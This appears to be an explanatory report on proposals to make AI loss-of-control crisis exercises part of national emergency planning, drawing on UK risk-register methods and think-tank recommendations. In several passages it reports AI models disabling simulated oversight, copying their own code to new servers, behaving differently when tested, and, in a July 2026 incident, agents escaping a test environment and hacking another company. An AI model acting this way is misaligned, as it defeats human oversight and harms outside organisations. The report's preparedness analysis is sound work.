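# Proposals to make AI crisis exercises part of national emergency planning

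## How governments plan for and rehearse emergencies

In an AI crisis exercise, officials practise their response to an AI emergency. An AI emergency is an event involving artificial intelligence that is serious and urgent enough to need a national government response, whatever its cause. Governments already hold such exercises for pandemics, cyberattacks and power failures. Think tanks, government-commissioned researchers and legislators have proposed that governments also rehearse for AI emergencies, particularly ones in which people lose control of an AI system.

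AI crisis exercises would join a routine that governments already follow for other dangers. The United Kingdom is a useful example because its government publishes its methods and, in July 2026, published an account of a year's progress.

### The planning cycle

Governments plan for familiar emergencies such as flooding in a five-step cycle: they assess the risks, name a department to lead on each one, write a plan, rehearse it, and correct it.

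Governments start emergency planning by assessing risks. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the British government, describes a classified assessment of the most serious risks and a public version, the National Risk Register. A national risk register lists serious risks and scores the likelihood and impact of each. British officials look two to five years ahead, and panels of scientific and technical experts review their work. For each risk, the officials also write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which describes the worst form the risk could plausibly take. For flooding, that might be weeks of rain on soaked ground, several rivers over their banks at once and a large town without power. Planners don't use the worst scenario imaginable because no budget would cover it.

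Each risk then needs a lead department, the ministry or agency that plans for it and leads the response. The Cabinet Office reasons that whoever handles a subject day to day has the expertise, contacts and powers to deal with it in a crisis. For flooding in England, the lead is agreed in advance to be the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs. A risk that no ministry handles day to day has no obvious lead department.

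A flood plan sets out who watches the river gauges, who orders an evacuation and which schools open as shelters. It also needs a trigger, the stated condition that starts the response or raises its level, such as a water height at a particular bridge. Much of this work happens locally. Since September 2024 the British government has been checking what local areas can do, first on evacuation, shelter and coordination, then on flood response, fuel, telecoms and cyberattacks. The Cabinet Office says the results have helped departments find gaps between local and national plans.

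The Cabinet Office argues in its *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) that no plan can be considered reliable until people have exercised it and found that it works. A flood plan can look complete and still list a shelter on the flood plain, or a duty officer who retired last year. Exercises help find such errors while they are still easy to fix. The Cabinet Office also warns that an exercise that shows a plan to be perfect has probably wasted the chance to test something else.

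Fixing the problems an exercise reveals depends on an after-action report, called a post-exercise report in the UK. It records what the exercise showed and what must change, ideally with an owner and a deadline for each change. The UK's largest pandemic exercise, PEGASUS, ran over three main days and involved central government departments, the devolved governments and local responders. Its first findings fed into a pandemic strategy that ministers published in March 2026, but the full post-exercise report is not due until winter 2026.

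Errors made early in the planning cycle affect every later stage. Before Covid-19, the British worst-case scenario for a pandemic assumed influenza. The Cabinet Office has since widened its approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. Even departments that plan and rehearse competently will prepare the wrong response if the scenario is wrong, and this is a real danger for AI because its risks are so poorly understood.

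### Tabletop, command-post and live exercises

Emergency planners sort exercises by how much of the response is actually carried out. Ready Scotland's *Preparing Scotland Exercise Guidance* (2022) lists four types: discussion, tabletop, command post and live. American planners usually call a command-post exercise "functional" and a large live one "full-scale". *Exercise Types*, a guide from the Connecticut hospital system Yale New Haven Health, gives a rough idea of how many hours exercises typically take, though a ministry's timings may differ.

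| Kind | Who acts, and how | What it can test | Time and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Officials work through a simulated crisis in discussion, in their real or assigned roles | Whether the plan makes sense and people know their roles and powers | 4 to 8 hours at Yale New Haven Health; one roomful of people |
| Command post | Staff in crisis centres take decisions and pass messages for real, while organisers simulate everything outside | Staffing, communications, and decisions against the clock | 4 to 8 hours at Yale New Haven Health, sometimes several days; the staff of one or more crisis centres |
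| Live | Responders also deploy, with their equipment | Whether people and equipment can do what the plan assumes | From a small local test to several days at many sites |

A tabletop is the cheapest of these, but it still takes work. *Exercising Best Practice* (2024), the annexes to the Cabinet Office's guidance, includes a sample timetable that allows eight weeks from the first planning meeting to the exercise and another two to finish the report. In its sample scenario, an organisation's computer systems begin to fail without warning on the Tuesday after a bank holiday. Staff suspect a cyberattack but cannot confirm it. Some senior managers are absent, so the players must work out who may decide in their place. They must also make sure that everyone's salary will still arrive on the usual date. They then receive an inject, a new piece of information that forces a decision. It is an instruction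 for all users to log off and shut down their machines. A day later in the scenario, intruders wreck one of the offices.

Planners can run a tabletop before a plan is finished. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists developing new plans among the uses of discussion-based exercises. The British annexes also describe the stress test, a similar but more adversarial exercise in which facilitators deliberately challenge the players' assumptions. The annexes recommend stress tests for draft plans, new risks, and risks of low probability and high impact, and AI loss of control fits that description well.

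A command-post exercise tests decision-making under pressure without deploying anyone in the field. One sample objective in the Cabinet Office's guidance is to run a national crisis cell at full capacity for 48 hours, which would expose problems with shifts, handovers and exhausted staff that an afternoon's discussion could not. NACCHO, the American association of county and city health officials, reserves the term "full-scale" for exercises with "boots on the ground", such as those involving firefighters and mock victims.

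The British government's news story *UK response to national security emergency tested through nationwide exercise* (2025) describes Octacine 2, an exercise that rehearsed military support for armed police after an event such as a major terrorist attack. More than 120 people from the armed forces, policing and government took part over three days. The live portion sent personnel to 11 sites across Great Britain.

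The choice between a tabletop exercise and a live test depends on what a government needs to find out. A tabletop exercise could reveal that no official in the room knows who has the authority to order a data centre to disconnect a customer. The government would need a live test to find out whether the disconnection works and how long it takes.

### All-hazards planning and continuity of government

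Governments use all-hazards planning to prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share, rather than writing a wholly separate plan for every danger. For example, a hospital needs a generator whether a flood, a storm or a cyberattack has cut the power. The UK applies this principle by assessing 23 national response capabilities against the worst-case scenarios in a common set of planning assumptions.

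Arrangements for lost power, failed telecoms or a frightened public largely exist already, which helps anyone preparing for an AI emergency. But all-hazards planning deals with the effects of emergencies, not their source. That is tolerable in a flood, because the rain stops. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI incident may not end by itself. If officials contain a system by cutting off its networks or power and then restore them without having removed the threat, the system is no longer contained. An all-hazards plan therefore needs an AI-specific part that deals with the system itself.

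Civil contingency planning protects the public and essential services. In the UK its legal basis is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which sets duties for local responders and allows emergency regulations in the most serious cases. Continuity of government planning keeps essential state functions and lawful decision-making going during a catastrophe. In a flood, for example, civil contingency planning covers getting families out of their houses, while continuity planning covers how a minister can still sign a valid order if the water puts the ministry's own offices and computers out of action. Continuity planning grew partly out of preparation for war, and the Cabinet Office is now updating the old "War Books", the central protocols for how departments would respond to conflict and threats against the UK mainland.

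### What AI loss of control means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems running "outside of anyone's control", where people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or code and operating a computer. The definition has unusually wide backing, since more than 100 experts contributed to the report and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel.

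Both halves of the definition matter. A chatbot that insults customers has escaped its owner's intentions, but the owner can switch it off. Bengio and colleagues identify three factors behind a real loss of control:

- the system has the capabilities to undermine control, for instance by hiding what it does, carrying out long plans or evading attempts to shut it down;
- it has a tendency to use those capabilities in that way;
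- people have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the opportunity. An AI agent with access to cloud computing has openings that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

Misuse differs from loss of control in that a person uses an AI system for fraud, a cyberattack or work on a weapon, and the system does what the person wants. Investigators can look for a culprit. The two categories can overlap, because somebody could also build or instruct a system to undermine human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise counts the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems as a route to loss of control. An emergency could therefore begin as a crime and then escape the criminal's control.

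Ordinary software failures differ from loss of control because people can still stop them. AI systems invent facts, write faulty code and give bad advice, and the damage can be large. A defective update that grounded every airline would be a national emergency, but engineers could still withdraw it, so nobody would have lost control in the sense that Bengio and colleagues intend.

They also leave out a slower, "passive" form, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer supervise the results. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK's upper house, says the causes include decisions that are too fast or complex to follow, too much trust in automated answers, and competitive pressure to automate. However serious this process is, it is a poor subject for an emergency exercise because it has no obvious starting point.

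Other definitions of loss of control are broader. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which the British government commissioned from the research organisation RAND, describes human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. That includes cases in which recovery is merely difficult. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Gruetzemacher prefers the narrow definition because it isolates the catastrophic cases. However, nobody can be sure that regaining control will be extremely costly until they have tried, so a response that waited for the definition to be met would start too late.

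Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely such scenarios are, with some thinking them implausible and others considering human extinction a possible outcome. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, although in laboratory tests models had disabled simulated oversight and, in at least one study, copied what they identified as their own code to new servers. The Singapore document, from August 2026, still treats the evidence as showing separate component capabilities, not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control. It recommends continuous monitoring of models with strong cyberattack skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Emergency planners are used to this kind of uncertainty and prepare for many events that they do not expect to happen.

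### Why existing plans fit it badly

Flood planning starts from a map, but an AI system has no fixed location. It may run in data centres in several countries, and copies can run elsewhere. Gruetzemacher raises the possibility that a hostile system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices. In the tests that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, models could not yet reliably complete the steps needed to spread by themselves, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. But people can also spread them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, nobody can recall them. Britain gives responsibility for emergency response to the lowest suitable level, usually a local one, but it is hard to say which local area an AI model belongs to.

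A private company usually controls the AI system involved in an emergency. Its staff can read the logs, restrict access and shut the model down, and for most governments the company is also foreign. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on the developers' own testing and monitoring, with limited checks by independent evaluators. Private firms also run much of the electricity supply, but governments manage there with a sector regulator and a lead department that already work with the firms on emergencies. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library reported that the UK had no AI-specific legislation. Private ownership is less of an obstacle than the lack of such arrangements for AI, and governments can set those up.

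It may also be unclear whether an AI emergency has begun. Flood plans tie actions to river gauge readings, but Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Reassuring test results do not rule out an emergency, because some models can now detect when evaluators are testing them and may behave differently in use. Officials may also be falsely reassured by a lack of reports about a harm, which the Cabinet Office's guidance describes as a form of optimism bias. Crisis teams have some practice with this uncertainty because cyberattacks pose the same problem, as the sample tabletop shows. However, they may have less time to respond to AI incidents, some of which Gruetzemacher warns could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

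### What it means to institutionalise an exercise

One exercise teaches the people in the room, and then they change jobs. To institutionalise AI crisis exercises is to make them outlast the officials and ministers who first wanted them. That takes four things, and a government's claim to have done it can stand or fall by them:

- A named owner. One department or post answers for holding the exercise, in the way that a lead department answers for its risk.
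- A fixed interval. The British government has promised a national home defence exercise in 2027, which is a date. An interval would commit it to the one after that.
- A budget or a legal duty. Ready Scotland's *Exercise guidance* warns that exercises can take a lot of resources, both in planning and in the time of the right people. The Cabinet Office's guidance on exercising is neither statutory nor mandatory, so advice of that kind cannot protect an exercise when money runs short.
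- Tracked follow-up. Somebody records each lesson, who must act on it and by when, and later checks whether they did. The Cabinet Office asks planners to track the effort even where a change proves impracticable.

An exercise programme is a government's standing schedule of exercises, with an owner, a budget and reports. A single event may never be repeated, even if it has an owner, a generous budget and an excellent report.

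## Who has called for AI crisis exercises and what they asked for

At least eight groups of researchers, advocates and scientists published proposals on AI emergencies between February 2024 and March 2026. Most asked for contingency plans, better reporting or international agreements, and mentioned exercises only in passing. One American advocacy group made exercises its main request. Somani and colleagues at RAND asked AI companies, rather than governments, to hold exercises.

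### The first American proposals

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) is the earliest of these documents. The US State Department commissioned it from Gladstone AI, an AI safety company, and VentureBeat reported that work began in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. It sets out an action plan against the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control. The plan followed more than 200 conversations with officials, cloud providers, security experts and people at the leading AI companies.

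One of the plan's five parts, on preparedness, recommends that the government create working groups across agencies, train officials, agree on the warning signs of an AI incident, and coordinate "the development of scenario-based contingency plans". The executive summary does not ask for exercises. Training and written scenarios are similar, but an agency could complete both without finding out whether its contingency plans work.

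In this scheme, contingency planning also helps to decide how strict regulation should be. Harris and colleagues define the "AI breakout timeline" as the time someone would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current state of the art. Their example regime aims for 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. They expect regulators to adjust such thresholds according to the lead time contingency planners need. If an exercise showed that agencies needed a year to organise a response, regulators would have a reason to keep the breakout timeline longer than a year.

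The State Department commissioned the report, but a notice at the front says that the contents do not reflect the views of the Department or the US government.

Later in 2024 Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the federal government could handle an AI emergency. They divide the task into detecting a threat, escalating it to senior officials and responding to it, and they try out existing arrangements on three imagined cases:

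- **Loss of control.** A company's previous model made its research two to three times faster, and the new one makes it about ten times faster. The safety staff ask for a slowdown. The leadership refuses, because a less careful competitor might get there first. Over days or months fewer researchers understand the experiments, and earlier versions of the AI have designed most of the security meant to contain it.
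- **Theft.** A developer pauses work on a dangerous model until it has better safeguards. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and runs the model without them.
- **Biological weapons.** A company publishes a model's weights after its safeguards pass the company's own tests. Within a few months somebody finds a cheap way round the safeguards, and the model then makes biological weapons easier to develop.

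The paper uses its cases to look for gaps rather than to predict events, and it calls the details of its own AI takeover account "quite unlikely." The gaps it finds in escalation are the most useful to anyone designing an exercise. A tabletop exercise could expose two of them in an afternoon: a junior official might receive an alarming report from a company and not know whom to tell, and a senior official might hear that a model has become very good at AI research and see nothing alarming in it.

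Wasil and colleagues make ten recommendations. To detect emergencies, they want officials to interview researchers at the top three to five developers regularly, perhaps monthly. They also want a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, and auditors inside the companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The auditors would attend staff meetings and have privileged access to security information. An AI emergency preparedness unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, write plans and alert the president's advisers. This proposal is inspired by the White House office created after Covid-19 to prepare for pandemics.

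The paper's seventh recommendation is that "[r]egular drills should be established to ensure that the response machinery works". Officials could then use the results to revise their plans. The paper notes that FEMA's 2023 preparedness report listed emergency exercises among seven areas with significant gaps in the US. It also mentions tabletop exercises as a way to settle which agency does what, and wargames as a subject for future work. It does not say who would hold the drills or how often. The obvious candidate is the preparedness unit it proposes, which would handle plans and coordination but is not assigned the drills.

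There is little sign that the US government acted on the main request in both documents, which was for written plans. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergency preparedness, notes that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Incident reports would help officials detect an emergency, but without a plan officials would still have to improvise the response.

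### An international statement and a call for wargames

Scientists from several countries, including China and the US, addressed the international side of the issue in September 2024 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among leading researchers. The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, dated 8 September 2024, include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and, as Futurism noted, the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

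The first of the signatories' three main recommendations concerns emergency preparedness. As reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, it calls on states to agree on the "technical and institutional measures" needed to prepare for advanced AI, whenever it arrives. An international body would bring national AI safety authorities together. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), adds that these authorities would commit to a system of model registration and disclosures. The signatories also want "a global contingency plan" in case the risks become severe. Futurism found the statement strong on remedies but fairly vague about the risks, which makes it harder to turn into an exercise scenario.

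Citing Florida's preparations for Hurricane Milton, the Center for AI Policy's *Preparedness* (2024) noted that American agencies already hold wargames for cyberattacks, physical attacks and natural disasters, and argued that such work "should now be extended to anticipate the evolving threats from advanced AI". Its example of a technological disaster was the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which disabled millions of Windows computers and cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion.

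The Center for AI Policy makes the most direct argument for exercises in any of these documents, but the argument is thin. The group asked both Congress and the administration for "additional resources" without specifying a sum, an agency or a date. Because no particular agency was given a task, it would be difficult to show that any later wargame responded to the appeal. The CrowdStrike outage is a good example of how far a technical failure can spread, but an exercise modelled on it would rehearse recovery and leave out the harder problem of a system that resists correction.

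### Requests to companies, agencies and the European Union

In a RAND study of loss of control published in July 2025, Somani and colleagues write that AI developers should set up clear escalation procedures and "conduct regular training exercises to ensure their effectiveness". The companies would run these exercises to test whether an engineer's warning reaches someone who can act on it. Somani and colleagues ask governments for a shared definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, better tracking of computing resources and protection for whistleblowers. They also ask governments to consider making incident reports compulsory.

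Company drills are worth having because a developer's staff will probably see the first signs of a crisis. The drills cannot replace a government's own exercise, because a company can rehearse its call to a ministry but cannot find out whether anyone there would understand the call or have the authority to act on it.

The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in the same month. According to the National Law Review, the plan calls on the government to promote the "incorporation of AI Incident Response actions into existing incident response doctrine". It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to issue guidance on AI-specific threats. Researchers at the think tank IAPS welcomed another measure in the plan, a centre where operators of critical infrastructure would share information about AI threats.

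These measures overlap with what Harris, Wasil and their colleagues requested in 2024, but that does not show that the proposals caused them. Adding AI to incident procedures is an obvious step for any government that already has them for cyberattacks. The measures also deal mainly with cybersecurity. They would help an electricity company whose AI software had a vulnerability, but they would help less if the AI system itself were the adversary.

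The government's Action Plan influenced the proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025, treats the plan as a sound blueprint that still lacks authorities, detailed rules and money. It recommends "regular tabletop exercises including government, private sector, and nonprofit representatives" so that people who would have to work together in an incident know one another beforehand.

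That is one line among sixteen. Several of the other fifteen would make the exercises more useful:

- contingency plans for AI risk scenarios, so that officials can act faster;
- a formal way to review incidents and learn from them;
- AI companies' help in updating the response playbooks of the federal cybersecurity agency;
- a lead role on AI risks for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's centre for testing advanced models.

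CNAS also wants the US to discuss incident response with other countries, adversaries included.

*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a joint study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe is not ready. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Its main recommendation is that the President of the European Commission should commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", led by someone of high political standing and finished within about six months.

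Most of the proposed "preparedness" report would deal with economic growth, computing capacity, labour markets and diplomacy rather than emergency planning. Emergencies appear in a list of questions for its authors, including "What contingency plan does Europe need if AGI arrives very quickly?" and a question about what expertise and procedures armies, intelligence agencies and pandemic bodies would need in an AGI crisis. The recommendations do not include an exercise.

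Negele and colleagues nevertheless identify a problem that an exercise could examine. EU decisions often need many governments to agree. They cite Hungary's veto, which delayed an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine and forced the other members to improvise. They ask how the EU could decide faster after a large AI accident or a loss of control, and which events should trigger the faster procedure. One possible trigger is a model that can work by itself on tasks lasting a month. National governments and EU institutions could rehearse such a case and find out what delayed the decision.

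To adopt the main proposal, the Commission would have to appoint a lead author, so its adoption would be easy to verify. Acting on the findings would take longer. Negele and colleagues modelled their idea on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, and they concede that European institutions had fully implemented only 43 of that report's 383 recommendations a year after its publication.

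### Arrangements made before a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, doubt that governments will agree on much before something goes badly wrong. They argue that the US and China each value an advantage over the other too highly to accept binding limits, but that a crisis could change this by making inaction too damaging. They want governments to draft agreements now, because nobody negotiates well in the middle of an emergency.

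Wilkinson and colleagues base their argument on three earlier crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and new rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this response to four conditions: the crisis hurt all the major powers, capable institutions already existed, people broadly agreed on what had happened, and a few bodies had the authority to act. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack led to stronger national cybersecurity authorities for similar reasons. Covid-19 was larger and more urgent than either, but it produced few lasting international arrangements because governments disputed its origin, blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

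Their main remedy is the "off-the-shelf" treaty, a text that negotiators prepare in advance and leave unsigned until there is political support for it. The precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in cooling. The United States had a full draft years before other countries were ready to accept it. For an AI treaty to work this way, states would first have to settle its scope, main obligations and technical language. They would need to write it in modules so that they could choose the parts that fit the crisis. They would also need to rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible.

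For domestic planning, the paper also recommends that governments give their AI safety institutes a formal, funded role in crisis response and define in advance the conditions that activate emergency powers. It suggests that putting AI on a national risk register could help define those conditions. It also proposes that allied countries form joint teams of technical experts to diagnose incidents quickly, as medical teams do in outbreaks.

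The paper discusses exercises only in a short passage on building "muscle memory". It reports that interviewees and the literature stressed the value of "scenario exercises, table-tops and wargames" for decision-makers. The passage is mainly about a skill it calls framing, which means explaining a crisis to the public in a way that wins support for a joint response without causing panic or blaming the wrong party. The paper expects civil society organisations and policy institutes, "in particular", to build this capacity. That may be the quickest way to start, because an institute can invite anyone and let officials speak freely. But it cannot require a ministry to attend or to correct a plan afterwards.

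Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend emergency back-channels between governments, like the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Six months later, the United States and China took a step in that direction. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November.

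The announcement fits the Chatham House proposal, but that is weak evidence that the proposal influenced it, because hotlines between rivals are an old idea and the IDAIS scientists had asked for emergency agreements two years earlier. The channel's value will depend on who answers a message at night, how technical staff join the conversation, and how much either government will disclose about an incident at one of its own companies. A joint tabletop exercise would be an inexpensive way to work these out before either side needed the channel in a real emergency.

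### How the requests compare

The table follows the wording of each document's recommendations. A dash means the column does not apply because the request is for a plan, an agreement or a study.

| Proposal | Who would run or lead it | Who takes part | How often | Scenario | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues: contingency plans and training | Working groups across US agencies | Federal agencies | – | Incidents involving advanced AI | Regulators take account of planners' lead times |
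| Wasil and colleagues: drills | Not stated | Federal staff; industry joins tabletops | "Regular" | Loss of control, theft of a model, biological weapons | Officials could update plans |
| IDAIS: agreements between states | An international body | National AI safety authorities | – | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI | Model registration and disclosures |
| Center for AI Policy: wargames | Not stated | Government agencies | Not stated | "AI-specific catastrophes" | Not stated |
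| Somani and colleagues: training exercises | AI developers | AI developers | "Regular" | Loss of control | Escalation procedures that work |
| CNAS: tabletops | Not stated | Government, companies, nonprofits | "Regular" | AI incidents | A separate mechanism for reviewing incidents |
| Negele and colleagues: a preparedness study | A lead author chosen by the Commission President | EU institutions, member states, outside experts | – | Arrival of AGI | Presentation to the European Council |
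| Wilkinson and colleagues: scenario exercises | Chiefly policy institutes and civil society | Decision-makers | Not stated | An AI crisis of any origin | Not stated |

None of the five requests for exercises specifies how often to hold them. Three contain the word "regular", which a government could satisfy with one exercise a year or one every five years. Somani and colleagues make developers responsible for the exercises, Wilkinson and colleagues look mainly to organisations outside government, and the other three requests don't specify who is responsible.

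An official could fairly easily fix the omission in two of those three. Wasil and colleagues propose a preparedness unit and CNAS proposes a lead role for CAISI, both within a few lines of the exercises, and either body could plausibly be responsible for them. A ministry that adopted either set of recommendations would only need to assign the exercises to that body and set a date. The Center for AI Policy's appeal names no such body.

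The proposals give even less attention to follow-up than to ownership. Wasil and colleagues come closest to addressing it when they say that agencies could revise their plans after a drill, but they don't say that agencies must. CNAS wants a review mechanism, but for real incidents. Extending it to exercises would take little extra work, since the process is much the same.

The proposals also differ on whether AI companies should take part. The Center for AI Policy mentions only government agencies, while CNAS includes companies and nonprofits. Including companies seems better for loss-of-control exercises, because the company operates the system and holds the logs. Without its staff, the organisers would have to invent answers to the officials' most important questions.

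Only Wasil and colleagues provide scenarios detailed enough to use, and a real event now supplements them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what CNAS describes as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment, getting onto the internet without permission and hacking another organisation. The target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

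In the response that Wasil and colleagues sketch, the government would halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and assemble experts within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs. But in the July incident, a full week passed between the end of the attack and the discovery of its probable source. An exercise that opened with a correct diagnosis would skip that week, when officials knew that somebody had attacked a company but not that the attacker was an AI system.

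### Whether crisis planning draws effort from prevention

The main objection to these proposals is that governments would do better to prevent an AI emergency. Few public servants understand advanced AI well, and those who spend months on scenarios have less time to test models or improve security at AI companies. An exercise might also persuade ministers that they have dealt with a danger when they have only talked about it. The objection is strongest for loss of control, because regaining control may be impossible, and a plan for the aftermath would then be of little use.

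Wasil and colleagues argue, in effect, that most good preparation is prevention. Nobody can take back stolen or published model weights, so for those two scenarios they want most of the effort to go into keeping the weights safe. In the loss-of-control scenario, they think the best time to intervene is before AI research starts to accelerate itself. Warnings from their proposed interviews, auditors and hotline would help a government either prevent an emergency or respond to one.

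They also claim that governments can invest in preparedness "without affecting innovation" while the argument over regulation continues. This is true of drills and briefings, but it is hard to accept for everything on their list. The list includes possibly confining the most powerful models to data centres with no outside connection, which would affect AI companies.

Harris and colleagues address the competition for effort between prevention and preparation by dividing the work into stages. Their plan begins with interim safeguards and export controls, and the government uses the time gained to build up oversight and its ability to respond. A government that followed this order would not have to choose between prevention and preparation, but it would have to fund both.

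Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and say that states and companies should ideally agree on a solution ahead of time. They recommend preparing for a crisis because they think such an agreement is out of reach for now. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes the same effort would otherwise produce a treaty. But the approach depends on a crisis severe enough to change minds and mild enough to leave governments able to negotiate, and a true loss of control might not be mild enough. Their account of Covid-19 also shows that a huge shock can pass without producing the expected reform. Still, the drafting they recommend would require states to discuss obligations and red lines now, and those talks could help with prevention even if no crisis came.

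CNAS researchers argue that practising incident response protects innovation, because a badly handled disaster could provoke a public backlash. They point to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which set nuclear energy back by decades. This is their answer to critics who fear that attention to risk will slow the industry down. They also think that waiting for complete evidence is unsafe, since countermeasures take time to develop.

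Negele and colleagues list among their open questions how Europe can avoid spending on "premature preparation" if AGI does not arrive soon. They answer in part that capacity built for a fast arrival would keep its value if AGI came slowly, while preparing for a slow arrival would leave Europe exposed if it came fast. This is plausible for trained staff and clear procedures, but less so for data centres, on which they fear Europe could waste hundreds of billions of euros.

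The objection therefore applies more strongly to some proposals than to others. A standing agency or a programme of resident auditors competes with prevention for scarce experts and large budgets, while a tabletop exercise needs far less of either. How much a tabletop helps prevention depends largely on where the scenario starts. If the AI system has already escaped, officials rehearse the part of the emergency in which they have the fewest options. They also find out whether their government could have prevented the emergency if the scenario starts earlier, with a call from a worried employee while the company can still pause the work and secure the weights.

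## Putting AI loss of control on a national risk register

Emergency planners cannot rehearse every danger, so they need a defensible way to choose. In the UK, they can start from the National Risk Register and the classified assessment behind it. Each listed risk has a scenario, a score and an owner in government, and exercise designers can adapt the scenario instead of inventing one. AI loss of control almost certainly has no entry of its own in the public register, although ministers say that one department keeps a separate register that covers it.

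### How a risk reaches the British register

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) draws directly on the classified National Security Risk Assessment. A department or agency is responsible for each risk and judges how likely and how harmful it is. Local resilience forums, in which emergency services, councils and health providers plan together, also use the classified assessment.

According to the 2023 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register*, officials used 25,000 pieces of data in the full assessment they finished in autumn 2022. They have since moved to a "dynamic" process and can add or rescore a risk whenever the evidence changes, so a new AI risk would not have to wait for the next full review.

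Officials begin by consulting experts and writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, and they score that scenario rather than the danger in general. The scenario has to be specific for experts to debate its likelihood, because "a flood" could mean one of the small floods that happen every winter. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the river-flooding scenario as a two-week event in a large urban area that leaves people without electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

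Officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact. The two scores are separate, so a risk can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The table shows both scales, with deaths and cost as examples of impact.

| Score | Likelihood in the assessment period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
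| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because every scenario in the assessment is fairly improbable. For impact, officials score harm to human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations, then combine the seven scores into one number.

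Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, using data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, they look only two years ahead because these threats can change much more quickly. They assess the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability.

Experts from industry, charities, universities and local government then challenge the draft. They fill gaps in the evidence, point out uncertainties and help to settle inconsistent scores. Each score has a confidence rating, and the register shows the uncertainty as lines extending from the risk's position on a chart.

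A finished entry lists the capabilities the country would need for response and recovery. This list is the most useful part for exercise designers, because they can test each capability. If an entry for a water failure lists tankers, designers can ask players where the tankers are and who may send them. An entry also helps organisations outside government prepare. In its advice on power cuts, for example, the UK government tells businesses to make sure critical sites have working backup generators.

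An entry also gives the risk a lead department. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government says that in a national power cut, the energy department would work with the electricity system operator to restore power, other departments would deal with the effects on their own sectors, such as hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate. If AI loss of control had an entry, the government would likewise need to decide who deals with the source and who deals with the effects.

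### AI in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 registers

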